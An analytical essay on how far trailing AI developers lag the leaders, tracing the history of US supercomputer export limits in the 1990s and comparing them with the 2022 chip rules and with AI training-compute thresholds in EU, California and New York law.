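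On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, better methods raise ability at fixed training compute by about 0.3 units a year, while the leading models improve by 0.55 because their developers also use more compute. A developer that started level with the leader but never enlarged its training runs would gain 1.2 units in four years, more than the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The leader would gain 2.2 units, so the developer would be well past the leader's old level but about as far below its new level as GPT-4 was below GPT-5.

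If two developers use equally good methods and expand their compute at the same rate, the one with more compute stays ahead indefinitely. On the same scale, ten times as much compute is worth 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress at the frontier.

In practice the leaders have expanded faster, as the growth of AI clusters shows, and Pilz, Heim and Brown expect them to have better methods too. The leaders can pay for the best researchers and keep the results secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Some of the largest companies also design their own chips, and probably get them for less than they charge outside customers.

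The lead shrinks on tasks where further ability stops being useful, because smaller developers can catch up. For example, programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. But in a contest, a small advantage can be worth a great deal. A trading firm with a slightly better model may take most of the profit, even if its rivals' models are better than anything that existed a year before.

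### The same model on more hardware

A large cluster remains valuable even when everyone has the same model, because a company with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies. At AISI's prices, one long attempt on a cyber range with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. A group with $10,000 could pay for about 217 attempts, and an organisation with $100 million could pay for more than two million.

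More computation can also make each copy more capable. The Decoder reports that Lyptus tested GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks. With a budget of two million tokens per task, the model could complete tasks that would take a human about 3.1 hours, and a budget of ten million raised this to 10.5 hours. Two users of the same model may therefore have quite different abilities, depending on how much computation they can afford.

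The most valuable use of many copies of a model may be AI research. A company with more chips can use more copies of its best models to help develop the next ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit to the leaders was perhaps noticeable but did not yet change the competition, and expected it to grow within a few years. It could then widen the gap in ability even if the gap in hardware stayed the same.

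Falling training costs, distillation and released weights end the period in which only the leader can do a particular thing. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Attackers have that ability even though much stronger closed models exist.

Larger budgets, secret methods and more copies of its models keep the leading AI developer ahead of everyone else. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, matching a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60.

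Pilz, Heim and Brown hope that leaders will use such an advantage for defence, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. AISI likewise describes the lag before an ability spreads as time for defenders to prepare. A lead offers less protection where attack is easier than defence. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

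## Export controls that relied on the lag

During the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. The policy assumed that those countries could not easily get such computers elsewhere, but ordinary machines kept reaching the limit. Between June 1991 and January 2002, the government raised the limit from 195 million to 190 billion operations a second. It grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, about as fast as the TOP500's entry level.

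The close match is partly luck, because the limit rose in uneven jumps. But limits set at two or three times the speed of the 500th machine fell behind it within two years.

### Theoretical operations per second

The controls grew out of a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, the two countries at first kept a list of about ten of the fastest models and published no rules, so manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 Mtops.

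Mtops stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. The exporter calculates it without running a test program, by taking the rate at which each processing unit could complete operations, adjusting it for the length of the numbers, and combining the units with a fixed formula. The adjustment multiplies the rate by 1/3 + w/96, where w is the number of bits, so 64-bit operations count in full and 32-bit operations count two-thirds. Unlike Linpack, Mtops also counts operations on whole numbers. For a scientific machine, one Mtops is roughly one megaflop/s.

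By early 1993 the limit covered some workstations. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company was now building machines that exceeded it. His administration wanted a limit of 2,000 Mtops but settled with Japan on 1,500.

The table gives the main changes. Those up to 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues. Most of the later ones come from *Export Controls* (1998) and *Export Controls* (2002), both by the audit agency of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The last column shows the TOP500 entry level at the time, interpolated in the same way as the rank lags.

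| Date | Limit (Mtops) | Buyers affected | Entry level (Mflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Varied by country | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Varied by country | 660 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military users in countries such as China and Russia | 2,300 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian users in the same countries | 2,300 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | Lower-risk countries outside Western Europe and Japan | 2,300 |
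| August 2000 | 28,000 | Countries such as China and Russia | 49,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same | 64,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same | 124,000 |
| April 2006 | Replaced by a new measure | | 2,070,000 |

The table omits two smaller changes, in 1999 and early 2000. GAO counted seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002. In 1999 the government promised to review the limits every six months, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), which ran the controls.

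In January 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia was three times the entry level. With the entry level growing by a factor of 1.94 a year, the 500th machine needed ln(3)/ln(1.94), or 1.7 years, to reach it. The 190,000 limit started at 1.5 times the entry level, which the 500th machine would reach in about eight months by the same calculation. It was still the limit in April 2006, when the 500th machine was eleven times as fast as the limit allowed. These comparisons make the limits look higher relative to the list than they were, because the list uses Linpack speeds, which are lower than the theoretical speeds used for the limits.

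Export limits aged faster than the speeds of flagships such as the CM-5 because they started much nearer the bottom of the list.

The 2006 measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the peak speed of vector processors by 0.9 and of other processors by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflop/s, or a peak of 2.5 teraflop/s for a machine without vector processors. This was again just above the list's entry level.

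### A window between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method that would give the same answer whoever applied it. They started from the conditions that make an export control worthwhile. Some important military problems must require fast computers, some hostile or risky country must be capable of working on those problems, and the computers must be of a kind that governments can track.

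These conditions set two bounds on the control limit. The lower bound is the highest speed that a country of concern can get regardless of the controls. A limit below it burdens exporters without restricting what that country can get. The upper bound is the lowest speed needed by any important application that requires more than the lower bound. A higher limit would let a buyer get a machine fast enough for that application without a licence. Once the lower bound is enough for every important application, no useful limit exists.

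Better chips raise the lower bound, while better algorithms lower the upper bound by reducing the speed that a given application needs. New applications that need the fastest machines can raise the upper bound again, but they may not appear fast enough to keep it above the lower one.

To find the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 applications from the US Department of Defense and asked specialists for the slowest computer that would do the job. The specialists were not used to this question because they always wanted faster machines, and the researchers had only about three months for the whole study. Many research applications needed less than 1,000 Mtops. Computers whose export nobody could control were already fast enough for first-generation nuclear weapons and much code-breaking. One group of applications, including submarine-detecting sensors and radar imaging,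 began at about 7,000 Mtops, and another, including military weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995, so a useful limit could lie anywhere between that and 7,000 Mtops. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. If they were right, radar imaging would be beyond control within about two years and weather forecasting within five.

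### What made a computer uncontrollable

The lower bound depended mainly on how manufacturers sold their machines. A manufacturer knew where its computers were if it installed a dozen huge ones itself, but not if it sold thousands of small ones through dealers to buyers who could resell them. Goodman and colleagues also considered a machine's size, age and price, and how easily its owner could make it faster.

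In 1995, Silicon Graphics' Challenge computers met all these conditions. The company had sold several thousand, many through other firms. An owner could turn the machine off, insert more processor boards and restart it without telling anyone. A related model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer could legally import a small version and add processors later, so the researchers counted such machines at their largest possible size.

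Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after its first sale, once enough copies were in use and a second-hand market had formed. This let them forecast two years ahead, since the models entering the market in 1995 would set the bound for 1997. The two-year assumption was the least certain step. Workstation makers often made 70% to 90% of a model's sales within two years, and Goodman and colleagues accepted that some models might become uncontrollable after only one.

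The lower bound also had to take into account machines that countries of concern built themselves. India had started building its own supercomputers after finding foreign ones expensive and the conditions on their use too strict. Its Param 8600, made from commercial processors, had a peak of 1.5 gigaflop/s, and the makers installed more than 30 Param machines in India and abroad. By 1995, however, the fastest uncontrollable American computers had overtaken most such machines, so the American computers set the bound.

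Linking many small computers was another way round the limit. Workstations, network cables and the software to coordinate them were freely available, so no government could stop anyone from building a cluster. Goodman and colleagues still left clusters out of the lower bound because the links between the computers were 10 to 100 times slower than those inside a single large machine. The slower links hardly mattered for independent tasks, such as drawing separate parts of an image, but they severely slowed weather models, in which each part of the calculation repeatedly depends on results from neighbouring parts. In most of the tests they cite, adding computers to a cluster helped little beyond about 8 to 12 machines.

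This choice made the lower bound cautious, but it also meant that the estimate would soon be out of date, because clusters were improving quickly. Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that controls were still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding applications that were vital, within the reach of a country of concern and dependent on a controllable machine. When the government released their study, the Bureau of Export Administration listed the networking of small systems among the developments that made control harder.

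In their 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues also found that the lower bound was close to the median of the TOP500, and they expected the two to rise together for at least a couple of years. A given speed therefore became uncontrollable at about the time the 250th machine reached it. The time until the top machine's speed became uncontrollable was a kind of rank lag, measured to 250th place instead of 500th.

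### What GAO disputed

In January 1996 the government raised the limits, with the Stanford study as a key part of its case. Exporters then needed far fewer licences, and the number the government issued fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

GAO agreed that owners' ability to upgrade computers without the maker's knowledge was weakening the controls. But it found no empirical evidence in the study by Goodman and colleagues that machines up to 7,000 Mtops were, or soon would be, uncontrollable. They said that tracking became difficult somewhere between about 200 machines and several thousand, a range too wide to test. They called the cost of control intolerable without estimating it. The government had asked what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but they described what the American military did with them. The lead author told GAO that the data did not exist.

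GAO's own market survey, however, found that American firms dominated foreign sales and that their main competitors, in Japan, Germany and Britain, worked under similar controls. GAO concluded that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from foreign makers without restrictions.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because GAO asked whether foreign companies would sell the machines, while Goodman and colleagues asked whether American machines would get past the controls. A country that can get an American computer through a dealer does not need a Japanese one. GAO was right, though, that nobody had measured how many machines got past the controls. The government gave it no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an exported machine. But exporters had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

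The government did not follow the framework closely either. The study put the lower bound at 4,000 Mtops or more, but the 1996 rules set the limit for military users in China and Russia at 2,000. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that number.

By 2002 the government was raising limits before the market had caught up with them. It justified the jump to 190,000 Mtops by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. An industry group had asked for the change, and defence officials told GAO that the new limit was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on what military users might do with the machines. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the US Defense Department's needs.

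Agencies still disagreed about clusters. The State Department argued that clusters had made control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single large machine. GAO took the more cautious side, noting that custom-built clusters were hard to operate. Even so, the TOP500 suggests that high speeds were spreading quickly. By the interpolation, 500 machines were already faster than 124 gigaflop/s in January 2002, though presumably few of them were in the countries that the controls targeted.

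The history of the limits is an imperfect record of how fast computers spread, because officials also responded to the end of the Cold War, to lobbying and to forecasts that proved wrong.

### The supercomputer definition of 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of supercomputer parts and advanced AI chips to China. The rules define a supercomputer as a machine with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, that fits within 41,600 cubic feet (about the volume of 400 large racks). Amendments in October 2023 extended the restrictions to more countries but kept these numbers.

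The definition is fixed at 100 petaflop/s, but it started much further above the bottom of the TOP500 than the limits of the 1990s did. In November 2026, it is still 35 times the entry level. The formula gives the time the 500th machine would need to reach it.

| Yearly growth of the entry level | Years until the 500th machine reaches 100 Pflop/s |
|---|---|
| 1.91 (before 2008) | 5.5 |
| 1.55 (after 2008) | 8.1 |
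| 1.137 (since 2020) | 28 |

The performance of the 100th machine is already 22.74 petaflop/s and has grown by a factor of about 1.37 a year since 2019. At that rate it would reach 100 petaflop/s in less than five years. So how long the definition covers only a small group depends heavily on whether "small" means 100 machines or 500.

For China, the definition fails one of the tests that Goodman and colleagues proposed, which is that the limit should be no lower than the performance of the fastest machines a country of concern has built itself. LineShine runs at 22 times the 100-petaflop/s limit. The restrictions may still have delayed such machines or made them more expensive. They also matter for AI, but LineShine's rank doesn't measure that effect because the machine has none of the accelerators that AI developers mostly use.

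### Training-compute thresholds

Newer laws set thresholds for training compute instead of speed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same number. These laws impose safety duties on developers and do not try to prevent training. But they use compute to identify a small group of models, so growth in compute can undermine them in the same way.

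None of these numbers changes automatically. The European Commission can change the European one without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

Based on estimated chip and power costs at Colossus, a training run at the European level of 10^25 FLOP costs about $8 million, and one at the American level of 10^26 FLOP costs about $80 million. These figures exclude staff, experiments and failed attempts. The European level is already below the $10 million used earlier for price lags. If computation per dollar grows by 32% a year, as it has for leading AI clusters, the cost of a run at the American level will fall to $10 million in about seven and a half years. Large companies can afford such a run long before then, and forecasters expect dozens of models above 10^26 FLOP by the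 end of 2028.

A developer that starts with a tenth of the leader's training compute, and increases it as fast as the largest training runs have grown, reaches any given level of compute about 19 months after the leader. That is close to the two years that Goodman and colleagues allowed for exports of a new computer to become uncontrollable.

Better methods cause the opposite problem by letting capable models stay below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the European threshold, and that GPT-5 itself is below the American one. The European Commission can still designate a model that falls below its threshold. Goodman and colleagues allowed for the same effect in the 1990s, when better algorithms let users run a military application on a slower computer.

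### Moving thresholds and control of chips

One way to keep export limits from going out of date is to tie them to the frontier. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them. A government could, for example, set the limit at the speed of the 100th machine on the latest TOP500, so that it would always cover about 100 listed machines. For AI models, a limit at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would work similarly, since the number of new models above it is expected to stay at around 15 a year.

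But indexing keeps the group small by lifting controls on speeds that were once restricted, and those speeds are just as useful for designing a weapon after the leading computer improves. If a particular speed is dangerous, the limit should stay there for as long as anyone can enforce it. Indexing makes more sense when the concern is whoever is ahead, or when regulators can supervise only a few developers.

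Fixed limits became outdated quickly in the 1990s, when the 500th machine was improving 1.9-fold a year, but they last longer when growth is slower. At the growth rate since 2020, the 500th machine would have taken more than eight years to reach the 1996 limit of 7,000 Mtops, instead of less than two. AI clusters have been growing faster than either rate, so a fixed limit on their size would become outdated even sooner than the limits of the 1990s did.

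Control over chips could also change the result. In the 1990s, buyers around the world could get the processors used in fast machines because manufacturers made them for ordinary workstations, and engineers in India, China and Russia built parallel computers from them. The 2022 rules restrict the most advanced AI chips. If the rules work, the result depends on how fast computing grows in the restricted country, which could be much slower than elsewhere. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. This is consistent with a chip shortage, but smaller budgets in China could also explain the gap.
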